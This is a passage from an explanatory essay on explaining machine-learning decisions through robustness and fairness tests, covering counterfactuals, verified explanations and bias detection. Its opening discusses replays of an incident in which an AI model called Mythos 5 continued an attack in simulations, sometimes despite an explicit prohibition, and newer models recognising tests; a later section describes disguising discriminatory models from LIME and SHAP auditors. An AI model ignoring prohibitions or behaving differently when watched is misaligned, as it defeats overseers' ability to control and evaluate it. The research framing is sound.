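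One change did make a large difference. When the researchers kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. In Woodward's terms, the model's conduct depended on whether the summary contained a prohibition, not on what the summary revealed about the target. This is explanatory information obtained entirely from behaviour. It is also worrying that the model continued in three runs despite the prohibition.

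The investigation's comparisons between models are harder to interpret because two versions of a model differ in too many ways at once to isolate a cause. The raw approval rates in postcodes A and B had the same problem. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of a similar attack in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to recognise that they were taking a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall reflects better conduct and how much better recognition of tests.

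They are similarly cautious about where the behaviour came from. They hypothesise that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no detailed information about Anthropic's training process and call their evidence indirect. Replaying the incident can't settle this, because every replay starts from the same trained model. Someone would have to train another version without favouring such conclusions and run the same replays on it.

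## When a robustness test yields an explanation

The researchers who replayed the Mythos 5 incident chose each edit by hand. Robustness tests usually use a program instead, which can search through far more changes than a person could write out. How much a test explains depends on what the program reports. Some programs report one score for the whole model, while others identify the features that determined a particular decision and prove that no small change to the remaining features would have altered it.

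### A single score

Suppose a network correctly labels 70% of a set of blurred photographs. That figure doesn't explain any of its answers. If the network labels 90% of the same photographs correctly without the blur, the comparison shows that blur caused the extra errors. Changing the postcode on 100 loan applications explained part of the gap between postcodes in much the same way. But neither figure shows which part of any photograph the network relied on.

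CERScore, the average distance between inputs and their counterfactuals, has the same limitation. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) used it to compare three image-recognition networks on 5,000 photographs. The paper defined distance as 1 divided by an index of visual similarity, so a score close to 1 means that barely visible changes could alter a network's answers. Inception-v3 scored 1.17, MobileNet 1.08 and ResNet-50 1.06, with the last two too close to separate. The scores could help someone choose a network, but they don't identify any feature of any photograph. However, calculating them required generating thousands of altered images, each of which holds more information about one decision than the average does.

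### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Some researchers would call such an altered image an adversarial example, and others would call it a counterfactual explanation. As Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out, one formula can produce both. Among all inputs x′, find the one that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

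Here y is the output the searcher wants, d measures how far x′ is from the actual input x, and d′ measures how far the model's output is from y. The constant λ sets how much reaching y matters compared with staying close to x.

According to Freiesleben, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning in 2017, described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive upper limits on how much their results can differ. For the lender's model, if the postcode is fixed and distance is measured in a straight line, a program designed to help Ana and one designed to trick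 the lender would both return 3.5 more income and 3.5 less debt.

If both programs return the same application, it is hard to see how only one of them could explain why she was refused. Researchers have still proposed several differences between the two.

One proposed difference between a robustness test and an explanation is purpose, which Linardatos and colleagues also cited. Freiesleben replies that a definition shouldn't depend on what someone intends to do with the result, and that hiding a change and highlighting it differ only in presentation.

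Plausibility is another proposed difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't always hold. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought that adversarial examples often describe inputs that could never occur, yet attacks also work on physical objects, such as a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. Counterfactuals can be implausible too. When Sharma and colleagues searched for a change that would remove a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, their program lowered the patient's body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which they call infeasible. When they set limits on each feature, it lowered the patient's glucose instead. The first result still shows that the model's output depends on body mass index, but it is little help in understanding the model's predictions for the patients it is likely to be used on.

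A similar problem arises when the person can't act on the result. For another patient, the program without limits changed the age from 34 to 44. Like Ana's move to postcode A, this change is bad advice but still gives part of the reason for the model's output.

Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual, must get a wrong output. The usual definition of local robustness has no such requirement. If a classifier always labels handwritten digits correctly, a search can still find the closest image to a given 3 that the classifier labels 9. That image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because it really is a 9.

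However, the difference concerns the model's relation to the world and has little bearing on what anyone learns about the model. In another of Freiesleben's examples, a bank's online form asks how many pets an applicant has. An applicant who would otherwise be refused a loan gets one by claiming two more pets than she has. If pets have nothing to do with repaying loans, the right decision is the same for both versions of her application, so the model must be wrong about one of them. The altered application is adversarial only if she would have defaulted, because then the approval was the mistake. If she would have repaid, the mistake was the refusal. In both cases, the two results show that the number of pets affects the model's decision.

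Freiesleben mentions closeness as a second, minor difference. A successful attack is still an attack if a closer one exists, but a counterfactual is supposed to be the closest input with a different output. For explanation, closeness matters more than whether the output is wrong. Suppose a search finds an approved application that differs from a woman's in income and gender, although changing the gender made no difference. She would conclude that the bank had discriminated against her. Under most distance measures, the closest approved application can't contain an unnecessary change like this, because undoing it would produce a closer approved application.

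Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are formally equivalent and differ in what the inputs mean to people. Income and debt mean something to an applicant, but the brightness of one pixel doesn't. Freiesleben objects that researchers have built adversarial examples for tables of meaningful data, and meaningful counterfactuals for images. The objection counts against using meaning to define the difference, but meaning is still a good guide to which results explain anything. Sharma and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.46% accuracy, then generated counterfactuals that look almost identical to the originals. These meet their definition of a counterfactual, yet a person comparing the images can't tell what changed the network's answer. In one of Freiesleben's adversarial images, by contrast,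 visible dots around a 0 make a network read it as a 5. This image would show a postal service that stray marks can send a letter to the wrong address.

### One search with several uses

Sharma and colleagues treat the two concepts as interchangeable and use one search for everything. Their program, CERTIFAI, starts with random inputs that get a different output from the original input and keeps those closest to the original. It then changes some of their values at random, swaps values between them, discards any inputs that no longer get a different output, and repeats this for hundreds of generations.

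The closest surviving input is the explanation. The program can also count how often each feature changes across many people's counterfactuals, which gives a rough measure of the feature's importance to the whole model. For the diabetes model, glucose and body mass index ranked highest.

The fairness check uses the same distances as CERScore. For one person in a census dataset, Sharma and colleagues searched twice for the closest input with a favourable prediction, first keeping the person's race fixed and then allowing it to change. The distance fell from about 1.59 to 1.15, which they take as evidence that the model was unfair to this person. For another person, the distance stayed the same. They also average the distances within each group and call the result the group's *burden*. Black people and people listed as "Other" had the highest burdens.

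Burden is CERScore for one group, so the same distance can count as good or bad. Ana's straight-line distance from approval is 4.95. A larger distance counts as good in the robustness score because it makes the lender's decision harder to overturn, but it counts as bad in the burden because Ana has further to go.

CERTIFAI's counterfactuals have two weaknesses as explanations. The search rewards only closeness, and *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) criticises it for ignoring other desirable properties, such as changing few features. If distance is the sum of the changes, raising income by 7 counts as the same distance as raising income by 3.5 and cutting debt by 3.5, though Ana would probably find the single change easier to understand. The search also can't guarantee that it has found the closest counterfactual. If it missed a closer one,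 the model is less robust than the score suggests, and the explanation may include unnecessary changes.

### Confining the search to some of the features

A counterfactual shows one way to overturn a decision, but it doesn't show which features were enough to produce the decision. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, come closer to identifying them by attacking only some features at a time.

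Some robustness tests start from an existing explanation, such as a list of the most important pixels in an image. If the list is good, a small change to the listed pixels should be enough to alter the model's output, while a change to only the other pixels should have to be large. Each explanation therefore gets two robustness figures, which should be low for the features it names and high for the rest.

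Suppose one person explains Ana's refusal by her postcode and another by her income. With postcode A coded as 0 and B as 1, overturning the refusal requires a change of distance 1 if only her postcode changes, and 4.95 if only her income and debt change. It requires a distance of 7 if only her income changes, and 1 if only her postcode and debt change. The postcode explanation is better on both measures, because a smaller change to the feature it cites overturns the refusal and a larger change to the other features is needed to do the same.

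Hsieh and colleagues applied these measures to several popular methods, using 100 examples from each of three datasets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the pixels that SHAP ranked highest did slightly worse than randomly ranked pixels on the first measure and barely better on the second. Their own method, built to optimise the two measures, came first on both in every dataset. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, so they also tested it on two older measures, which replace features with reference values instead of attacking them. It came first in five of six comparisons.

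Their method can also explain why a network gave one answer rather than another, the type of question Miller says people usually have in mind. For a handwritten 7, the researchers asked which pixels kept the network from classifying it as a 9. The method picked out an empty area at the upper left, where extra strokes would close the loop of a 9. For a 2, it picked out the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete the digit. These answers come from robustness tests and are easy to understand.

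These results aren't guaranteed, however. Hsieh and colleagues use an attack program to estimate how much change is necessary, and a better attack might succeed with less. They didn't use verification programs, which can provide proofs, because those programs were too slow and often gave much looser estimates.

### Building an explanation from robustness queries

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give the clearest case of a robustness test that yields an explanation. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, they use proofs and work with two kinds of explanation. Let v be the actual input and ε the largest distance from v that they consider.

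An *abductive explanation* is a set S of features whose actual values guarantee the output:

for every x with ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, f(x) = f(v)

A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features that can change the output when they vary within distance ε and all other features stay fixed. Both abductive and contrastive explanations must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature leaves a set that no longer qualifies. Huang and Marques-Silva say that abductive explanations answer "why?" and contrastive ones answer "why not?".

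An abductive explanation is itself a robustness result, because the condition it must meet is the definition of local robustness with some of the features held fixed. Earlier work on abductive explanations required the guarantee to hold for every possible input, at any distance from the original, which made it hard to find these explanations with robustness tools.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Suppose a rival lender refuses anyone who earns less than 50, and also refuses anyone in postcode B who owes more than 10. Ana, who earns 45, owes 12 and lives in B, fails on both grounds. With no distance limit, her refusal has two abductive explanations: {income} and {debt, postcode}. Overturning it requires changing her income and either her debt or her postcode, so the contrastive explanations are {income, debt} and {income, postcode}. Each of these shares at least one feature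 with every abductive explanation, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this always holds, in both directions and for any ε. An abductive explanation guarantees the output as long as its features stay fixed. If it shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing the contrastive features could overturn the output while the abductive features stayed fixed, which would contradict the guarantee.

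To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with every feature fixed and frees one at a time. After each step, a robustness tool checks whether changes to the free features within distance ε can change the output. If they can, the program fixes the feature it just freed; otherwise, that feature stays free for the rest of the search.

Their example is a model with three inputs that returns 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and returns 0 otherwise. The actual input is (1, 1, 1), which gives 1. The changes to the three inputs may add up to at most 1. The program makes three queries:

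1. It releases x₁. Setting x₁ to 0 is within the limit and changes the output to 0, so x₁ must stay fixed.
2. It releases x₂. Now x₂ can rise to 2 at most, so x₂ + x₃ can reach only 3, which is less than 4x₁ = 4. The output can't change, and x₂ stays free.
3. It releases x₃ as well. The two changes together still can't exceed 1, so the sum still can't exceed 3, and x₃ stays free too.

The explanation is x₁ alone. As long as x₁ is 1, no change within the limit can alter the output.

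The same procedure works for Ana. Suppose the changes to her application may add up to at most 5, again with a change of postcode counting as 1. Releasing her income, and then her debt as well, doesn't overturn the refusal, because she needs 7 more points and the two changes together add at most 5. Releasing her postcode does overturn it. The lender could tell her, "We refused you because you live in postcode B. While you live there, changing your income and debt by up to 5 in total would not have made a difference." On the interventionist account, this is a partial causal explanation of the refusal, and it consists entirely of robustness results.

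Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five input features and 300 units, whereas earlier methods for abductive explanations could handle only a few tens of units. For each network, they chose three inputs and looked for an explanation at distance limits of 0.1 and 0.05. The explanations contained between zero and five features. Computing one took between 1.5 seconds and almost five hours, even though each needed only five queries.

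### Larger networks

Since then, researchers have produced guaranteed explanations for much larger networks, mainly by making fewer or faster queries.

Releasing many features at once would be quicker, but testing each one separately doesn't show that this is safe. Suppose Ana's postcode is fixed and her income and debt can each change her score by up to 4 points. Neither can overturn her refusal alone, but together they can add 8 points, and she needs only 7. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by calculating an upper limit on how much each feature could contribute to a different output, then releasing as many features as it can while their combined contributions stay within the margin. For Ana, it could release either income or debt but not both.

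In a deep network these upper limits are often far too high, so the program recalculates them repeatedly while restricting how many features can change at once. On a network that takes 1,024-pixel colour images, a single round released an average of 5.5 pixels, but repeated rounds released 476.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speed up the queries by reusing work from earlier ones. For instance, when their program looks for a change that alters the output, it starts from the most promising result of the previous search and varies only the newly released feature. On a small network for handwritten digits, the average time per explanation fell from 183 seconds with one-by-one testing to 21 seconds, and the explanation was the same size.

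| Source | Network | Distance limit | Features in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Marques-Silva | Aircraft, 300 units | 0.05 or 0.1 | 0 to 5 of 5 | 1.5 seconds to 4.8 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, 20 units | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits, about 230,000 units | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Digits, small convolutional network | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
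| Boumazouza and colleagues | Colour images, residual network | 2/255 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |

All but the first row are averages, and the one for the network with 230,000 units covers only three images. The rows also use different distance limits, so they don't show which program is better. Boumazouza and colleagues compared their program, FAME, directly with an earlier one, VeriX+. On the digit network in the table, VeriX+ needed 160 pixels and 57 seconds. FAME also produced smaller explanations on two of the other three networks. On the third, a traffic-sign network, its explanations were larger (333 features against 313) but much faster to compute. For the colour images, the paper also gives a less favourable average for the full procedure, which released 241 pixels, leaving 783 in the explanation.

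### What the guarantee depends on

The distance limit determines how informative these explanations are. If the limit is below 1, no allowed change to Ana's application can overturn her refusal, so the explanation is an empty set. If it is from 1 to just under 7, the explanation contains only her postcode. If it is 7 or more, changing her income or her debt alone could also overturn the refusal, so the explanation contains all three features. Each explanation is correct, but a letter that gave only her postcode as the reason would be misleading if it left out the limit. The units matter too, because a change of postcode counts as 1 only by convention.

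An empty explanation means that the model has passed the robustness test. Huang and Marques-Silva computed 135 explanations for the aircraft networks at each limit, of which 30 were empty at 0.1 and 63 at 0.05. An empty explanation tells its recipient that no small change to the input would change the output. That may be reassuring, but it doesn't identify any feature as a reason for the output, because this method finds reasons through the robustness queries that fail.

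Even at a fixed limit there can be several correct explanations, and the order in which the program releases the features determines which one it finds. The rival lender could tell Ana that her income was too low and never mention her postcode, since income alone guarantees the refusal. The order also affects how large the explanation is. On one traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues got explanations averaging 737 features with the order from an older program and 352 with their own. None of these explanations contains a feature that the program could drop while the rest stayed fixed, so an explanation with nothing superfluous can still be much larger than the smallest possible one.

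Verification tools also run out of time. If a tool can't settle a query, Huang and Marques-Silva's program keeps the feature fixed to be safe. The guarantee still holds, but the set may now include features that don't matter, and nobody can tell which ones. De Palma and colleagues found that, on their largest digit network, the standard procedure put an average of 452 pixels in the explanation because the tool couldn't settle the queries, without finding a single change that would alter the output.

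De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the features for which the tool reached no answer from those for which it found a change that alters the output. They also let the unresolved features vary in later queries, which makes such changes easier to find. On the same network, this produced the 457 pixels in the table, 207 of them with an example of a changed output. They consider the pixels with such examples the most informative part of the explanation, and in one of their images these pixels trace a recognisable change from one digit to another.

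The improvement has a drawback, which the paper's small example of a tumour classifier with nine features shows. Under the standard procedure, the tool proved that the eighth feature could vary safely as long as the sixth, seventh and ninth stayed fixed. Under the new one, the unsettled seventh feature was free to vary, and the eighth was included in the explanation as one of its more important features. So the tool can find a counterexample for a feature that is unnecessary once the rest of the explanation is fixed.

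Size is the hardest problem to solve with faster tools, because a correct explanation may be large. De Palma and colleagues say that an explanation covering much of an image is too coarse to provide meaningful insight, but their own explanations for the large digit network cover 58% of the pixels on average. An explanation of that size guarantees that changing the brightness of the other 327 pixels by up to 0.25 each could not alter the answer. This is an impressive robustness result, but a person who wants to know why the network read a digit as a 7 would have to find the reason among the 457 pixels in the explanation.

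## When a fairness test yields an explanation

A robustness search can explain a decision by finding a change that would alter it. A fairness test can do the same if it changes a loan applicant's details and reruns the model, but not if it only counts approvals. For either kind of fairness test, someone has to decide which details a fair lender should ignore, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

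### Three tests of one lender

The approval ratio of 0.70 comes from counting approvals, 60 in one group and 42 in the other. The ratio would be the same if the lender openly penalised the group with fewer approvals, if it penalised a postcode where many of that group live, or if that group had lower incomes.

A more direct test for discrimination is to switch an applicant's group and rerun the model. For this lender, the decision never changes because the model has no input for group membership. The test rules out the explanation that the model marks people down for belonging to group 2, but it doesn't show what causes the 18-point gap.

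Switching Ana's postcode gets her the loan, so this test does find part of the reason for her refusal. It doesn't show that postcode is a proxy for group membership. For that, the lender needs to know where the two groups live. Suppose its records look like this:

| | Approved in postcode A | Approved in postcode B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 53 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Group 2 | 13 of 20 | 29 of 80 | 42 of 100 |

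Postcode is a strong proxy for group, since 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 2 live in postcode A. The approval gap nearly disappears among people who share a postcode. In A, the lender approves 66% of group 1 and 65% of group 2, and in B it approves 35% and 36%.

The best-known example of this pattern comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, its graduate programmes admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the departments separately. Few showed a statistically significant difference between men and women, and about as many of those favoured women as favoured men. The overall gap arose because women had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into, not because admissions committees preferred men.

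A breakdown can mislead too. The lender could use its table to claim that it treats the groups alike once it accounts for postcode, but the postcode deduction may be what a regulator objects to.

Rerunning the model separates the effect of that deduction from the effect of differences in income and debt. When the lender resubmitted its 100 applications from postcode B with the postcode changed to A, it approved 12 more. If 10 of those 12 people belong to group 2, the approval totals become 62 and 52, and the gap falls from 18 points to 10. In that case, the deduction accounts for 8 points, and differences in income and debt account for the other 10. The rerun is still a fairness test, but it also partly explains the disparity.

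### Similar people, similar outcomes

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave individual fairness its standard form and argued that comparing counts across groups is a poor test of fairness. A lender could satisfy statistical parity by approving 51 people from each group while deliberately choosing the least creditworthy members of group 2. When those people defaulted, the lender could cite the defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group.

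Under their alternative, the model gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

This condition is hard to meet with a fixed cut-off. The chance of a loan jumps from 0 at a score of 29 to 1 at a score of 30, so the rule is fair only if two nearly identical applicants with these scores count as completely different. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the model decide partly at random. The lender could subtract debt from income and let the chance of approval rise steadily from 0 when the result is 25 to 1 when it is 35. The condition then always holds if the distance between two people is a tenth of the difference between their results, up to a maximum of 1. Ana's result is 33, so she would have an 80% chance of a loan in either postcode.

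Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues show in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* that a simple fairness criterion is a special case of robustness. In their general definition, a model is robust if every input gets the same output as all of its neighbours. For adversarial robustness, the neighbours are the inputs within some distance ε. For fairness, they are the inputs with the same unprotected features, however much the protected ones differ. An adversarial example that changes only protected features therefore proves that a model is unfair by this criterion, and programs that search for adversarial examples can also be used to test fairness.

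A failed fairness test also explains something similar to what a failed robustness test explains. It produces two applications that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter but get different results, so those differences must have changed the result. When a model passes, the tester learns that the features that differed didn't affect the result, but not what did.

The main difference is that the distance in a fairness test reflects an ethical judgement. Dwork and colleagues call finding a suitable distance one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

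Individual fairness also doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that it does only when the two groups are close under the chosen distance. If group 2 has lower incomes, and income counts as relevant, a lender can treat similar people similarly and still approve the two groups at different rates.

### Looking for bias in the reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) link fairness tests to explanations in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and they explain decisions with *sufficient reasons*, which are abductive explanations with no distance limit. They prove that a decision is biased if and only if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.

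A decision is unbiased exactly when at least one of its sufficient reasons contains no protected feature. If a sufficient reason contains no protected feature, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same and is unbiased. Conversely, if no change to the protected features alters the decision, then the unprotected features are enough to guarantee it. Removing the unprotected features that aren't needed leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

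Darwiche and Hirth mention zip codes as a feature that may deserve protection, so suppose Ana's postcode is protected. Her income and debt don't guarantee a refusal, because she would get the loan in postcode A. Her income and postcode don't guarantee one either, because with no debt she would score 35 and get the loan. Her debt and postcode don't, because a high enough income would outweigh them. So her only sufficient reason is income, debt and postcode together. The decision is biased because this reason includes the postcode, which agrees with the result of switching her postcode.

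With several protected features, the theorem identifies biased decisions that a test would miss if it changed only one feature at a time. In one of the paper's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. He is still admitted if a tester changes only his sex or only his hometown, but he is rejected if the tester changes both. His admission has two sufficient reasons, which are good grades with being male and good grades with a rich hometown. Each contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased.

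A tester who can check every possible applicant only needs to change one protected feature at a time. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that if changing several protected features alters a decision, then changing them one at a time must alter it at some step. For Bob's college, that step changes whether a woman with good grades who failed the exam comes from a rich hometown.

Explanations can also reveal bias in a model when the decision they explain is unbiased. The rival lender refuses anyone who earns less than 50 and anyone in postcode B who owes more than 10. Its decision about Ana is unbiased because her income alone is a sufficient reason for refusal, but her debt and postcode together are also a sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if a protected feature appears in any sufficient reason for any decision, the model must make a biased decision about somebody. Here, the rival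 would refuse an applicant who earns 60 and owes 12 if they lived in postcode B, but approve them if they lived in postcode A. A full list of the reasons for Ana's refusal reveals this bias, but switching her postcode would not.

People may disagree about whether such a refusal is fair to Ana. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a bank that refuses loans to all women and to anyone who is unemployed. If it refuses an unemployed woman, the bank can truthfully say that it would also have refused an unemployed man, and she can reply that being a woman was enough to get her refused. Ignatiev and colleagues call a decision *existentially fair* if at least one explanation of it contains no protected features, and *universally fair* if no explanation of it contains any. Her refusal is existentially fair because her unemployment is enough to explain it, but it is not universally fair because her being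 a woman is also enough.

The disagreement disappears for a whole model. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that a model passes the switching test on every possible input exactly when all its decisions are universally fair. This is the strongest formal case for treating a fairness test as a form of explanation, because the test's result is equivalent to a statement about every possible explanation of the model's decisions. A pass shows that none of those explanations includes a protected feature, but it doesn't show what the explanations are.

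They also ran the test on boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. The data covered reoffending, income, credit and promotions for firefighters. The models passed only 2 of 110 tests, each of which covered one model and one protected feature. The average time per test ranged from under a second to 87 seconds, depending on the dataset. A model fails if a single pair of possible inputs gets different results, and those inputs may not resemble any real person. A failure therefore proves that the model can depend on a protected feature, but it doesn't measure how many people that affects. An approval ratio measures how outcomes differ between groups of people, but it doesn't prove that the model depends on the protected feature.

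Listing every sufficient reason for a decision is often impractical because there may be exponentially many, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes. Darwiche and Hirth instead combine all the reasons into one logical formula, called the complete reason, and check that formula for bias. If the model is already in a suitable logical form, this takes time proportional to the size of that form.

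### Impossible comparisons and the choice of protected features

A switching test assumes that the altered person could exist. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when features limit each other. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and a company's model gives bonuses only to men. A woman who took the leave gets no bonus. Changing only her sex would produce a man who took three months of leave, which the law doesn't allow, so the test has no valid comparison and finds no unfairness.

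The explanations of the decision still reveal the problem. Her sex guarantees the refusal. So does her leave, because only a woman could have taken it, and someone looking for an unprotected reason might stop there. Cooper and Bousdira therefore discard an explanation if another one covers all the same people and more. Everyone who took the leave is a woman, but not every woman took it, so they discard "she took the leave" and keep "she is a woman". The only remaining explanation contains a protected feature, so they call the decision unfair.

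Ignoring such constraints can also make a fair model look biased. Programmers often store a category as several yes-or-no inputs, such as "male" and "female". Suppose a model gives a bonus to anyone marked male or female who met their goals. If a tester changes a man's "male" input to "no" without changing "female" to "yes", the model's output changes to no bonus, but the altered input describes nobody in a dataset where everyone is one or the other.

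A single query to a standard logic solver can settle whether a model passes the switching test, even with constraints. The better definition requires checking that every decision has an acceptable explanation, which in general belongs to a much harder class of problems. Cooper and Bousdira admit that this makes their definitions difficult to apply, but they prove that the switching test is enough in some circumstances, such as when no constraint connects protected features with unprotected ones.

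This still leaves open whether Ana's postcode should be protected. One option is to protect everything that a protected attribute influences, directly or through other features. Cooper and Bousdira describe a version of this that uses a diagram of causes and effects. It could be very restrictive for the lender, because if group membership affects where people live, what they earn and how much they borrow, all three of its inputs would be protected. Other researchers allow exceptions for influences that people in the field accept as non-discriminatory, which might include income but not postcode. Cooper and Bousdira leave that judgement to experts in each area.

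The lender can therefore use the theorem to determine whether Ana's postcode made the difference, but not whether using it was wrong. If only group membership is protected, the same refusal counts as unbiased, because no explanation of it mentions her group.

### Explaining the gap itself

Other methods start with a measured gap and try to find its sources. One of the earliest is quantitative input influence, which Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick proposed in 2016. It replaces an input with random values that are independent of the other inputs, and measures how much a chosen quantity changes, such as a single decision or the gap between two groups. Resubmitting the applications from postcode B was a simpler test of the same type, with a fixed postcode instead of random ones.

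How a SHAP-based method divides a gap among the features depends strongly on the choice of reference applicant. In an example that treats income and debt as one feature called finances, the method starts with 200 identical copies of the reference applicant, so the gap is zero. It then gives everyone their real postcode and finances, one after the other, in both possible orders, and averages the effects.

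Suppose the reference applicant earns 50, owes 10 and lives in postcode A. The lender would approve this person in either postcode, so adding the real postcodes first leaves the gap at 0. Adding the finances first produces a gap of 10 points, and adding the postcodes then widens it to 18. Postcode therefore contributes 4 points, the average of 0 and 8, and finances contribute the other 14.

Suppose the reference applicant earns 45 instead. The lender would approve this person in postcode A but not in B, so adding the postcodes first creates a gap of 60 points, because 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live in A. Postcode's contribution is then the average of 60 and 8, or 34 points, and finances get −16. Both splits correctly add up to 18. The resubmission result of 8 points is easier to defend because it measures something people might actually want to know, which is how much smaller the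 gap would be if the lender treated everyone as living in postcode A.

Most of the methods in *On Explaining Unfairness* use counterfactuals. The overview sorts the uses of explanations in fairness work into three categories: building better measures of unfairness, finding its causes, and designing remedies. CERTIFAI's burden, the average distance to a favourable result, belongs to the first category. A later measure combines burden with each group's rate of wrongful refusals, so a group scores badly if the model wrongly refuses many of its members and those people are far from approval.

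PreCoF is a method for finding causes of bias by comparing which features change in each group's counterfactuals. To find indirect bias, an auditor removes the protected attribute, retrains the model and checks whether other features matter more for one group. Suppose the counterfactuals for refused members of group 2 mostly change the postcode, while those for group 1 mostly change income. That would suggest the postcode is a source of the gap, but the lender would still need to check what else differs between the groups.

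Another method divides a gap among causal paths instead of features. For the lender, one path might run from group membership through postcode to the decision, and another from group membership through postcode and then income to the decision. This is more informative than dividing the gap by feature, but it requires knowing or assuming which features affect which.

Some methods search the training data for the records whose removal would reduce a model's unfairness the most. Ignatiev and colleagues have a simpler test for whether the data made unfairness unavoidable. It checks whether any two people in the records have the same unprotected features but different protected features and different outcomes. If such a pair exists, any model that reproduces the records perfectly must be unfair.

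Their example has five records of students who did or didn't enjoy a hike. Standard software produced a decision tree that predicts enjoyment from gender alone. But a rule that ignores gender, "it was sunny and there were no classes", fits all five records equally well. The learning program happened to produce an unfair model even though the data allowed a fair one.

The same test on real data found conflicting pairs in the reoffending and income records but not in the credit or firefighter records. Yet every model trained on the credit and firefighter records failed the switching test for every protected feature, which suggests the records didn't force those models to be unfair. The evidence is weaker for the credit data, which has 1,073 yes-or-no features for only 1,000 people, so few people are likely to match on every unprotected feature. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness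 with the example of a bank that records account numbers. Because each client has a different number, no two clients ever match, and the records always pass the test.

### Can explanations replace fairness tests?

If a fairness test can sometimes explain a model, an explanation might sometimes show whether a model is fair. Bordt and colleagues advise against relying on this, and an experiment supports their advice. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated as severely as possible and disguised them from both explanation methods.

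The disguise works because many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP feed to a model don't resemble any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these inputs. The program's decisions depended only on race or gender when the detector classified an input as real, and on an irrelevant feature when it classified the input as artificial. A lender could use the same trick to hide discrimination against its customers from an auditor.

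They tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table gives the share of cases in which the irrelevant feature displaced race or gender as the most important one:

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

In one LIME explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0 and the irrelevant feature received a weight of 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the disguise used two irrelevant features, it displaced race as the top feature in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The models built to fool SHAP also discriminated less consistently than intended, agreeing with the openly biased rule on 75% to 91% of test cases, while those built to fool LIME agreed with it on all of them.

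Counting favourable results by group would have immediately exposed the models that fooled LIME. On real cases they decided by race or gender alone, so one group always got the favourable result and the other never did. A count is hard to fool this way because it uses only real decisions, and a model that discriminates must do so in those. A switching test is more vulnerable because it also feeds the model an altered application. But an application with one changed feature looks much more realistic than those LIME creates by adding noise to every feature.

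These results concern deliberate deception and the standard 2019 versions of two methods. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt at a defence. Popoola and Sheppard think the underlying problem is structural, because observational data can't establish whether explanations treat groups fairly unless one adds causal assumptions. They argue that this limits every method that explains a finished model without using its internal structure.

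Explanations can also miss unfairness when nobody is cheating. *SoK*, a review of the field by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), reports explanations that look fair for unfair models, and explanations that rely on sensitive features for fair ones. A correct explanation can mislead too. Research on hospital models cites a study of a bank's credit limits in which gender had little importance, and concludes that the bank's algorithm didn't depend too much on gender. That may be true of the algorithm's direct use of gender, but it doesn't rule out a gap like the lender's.

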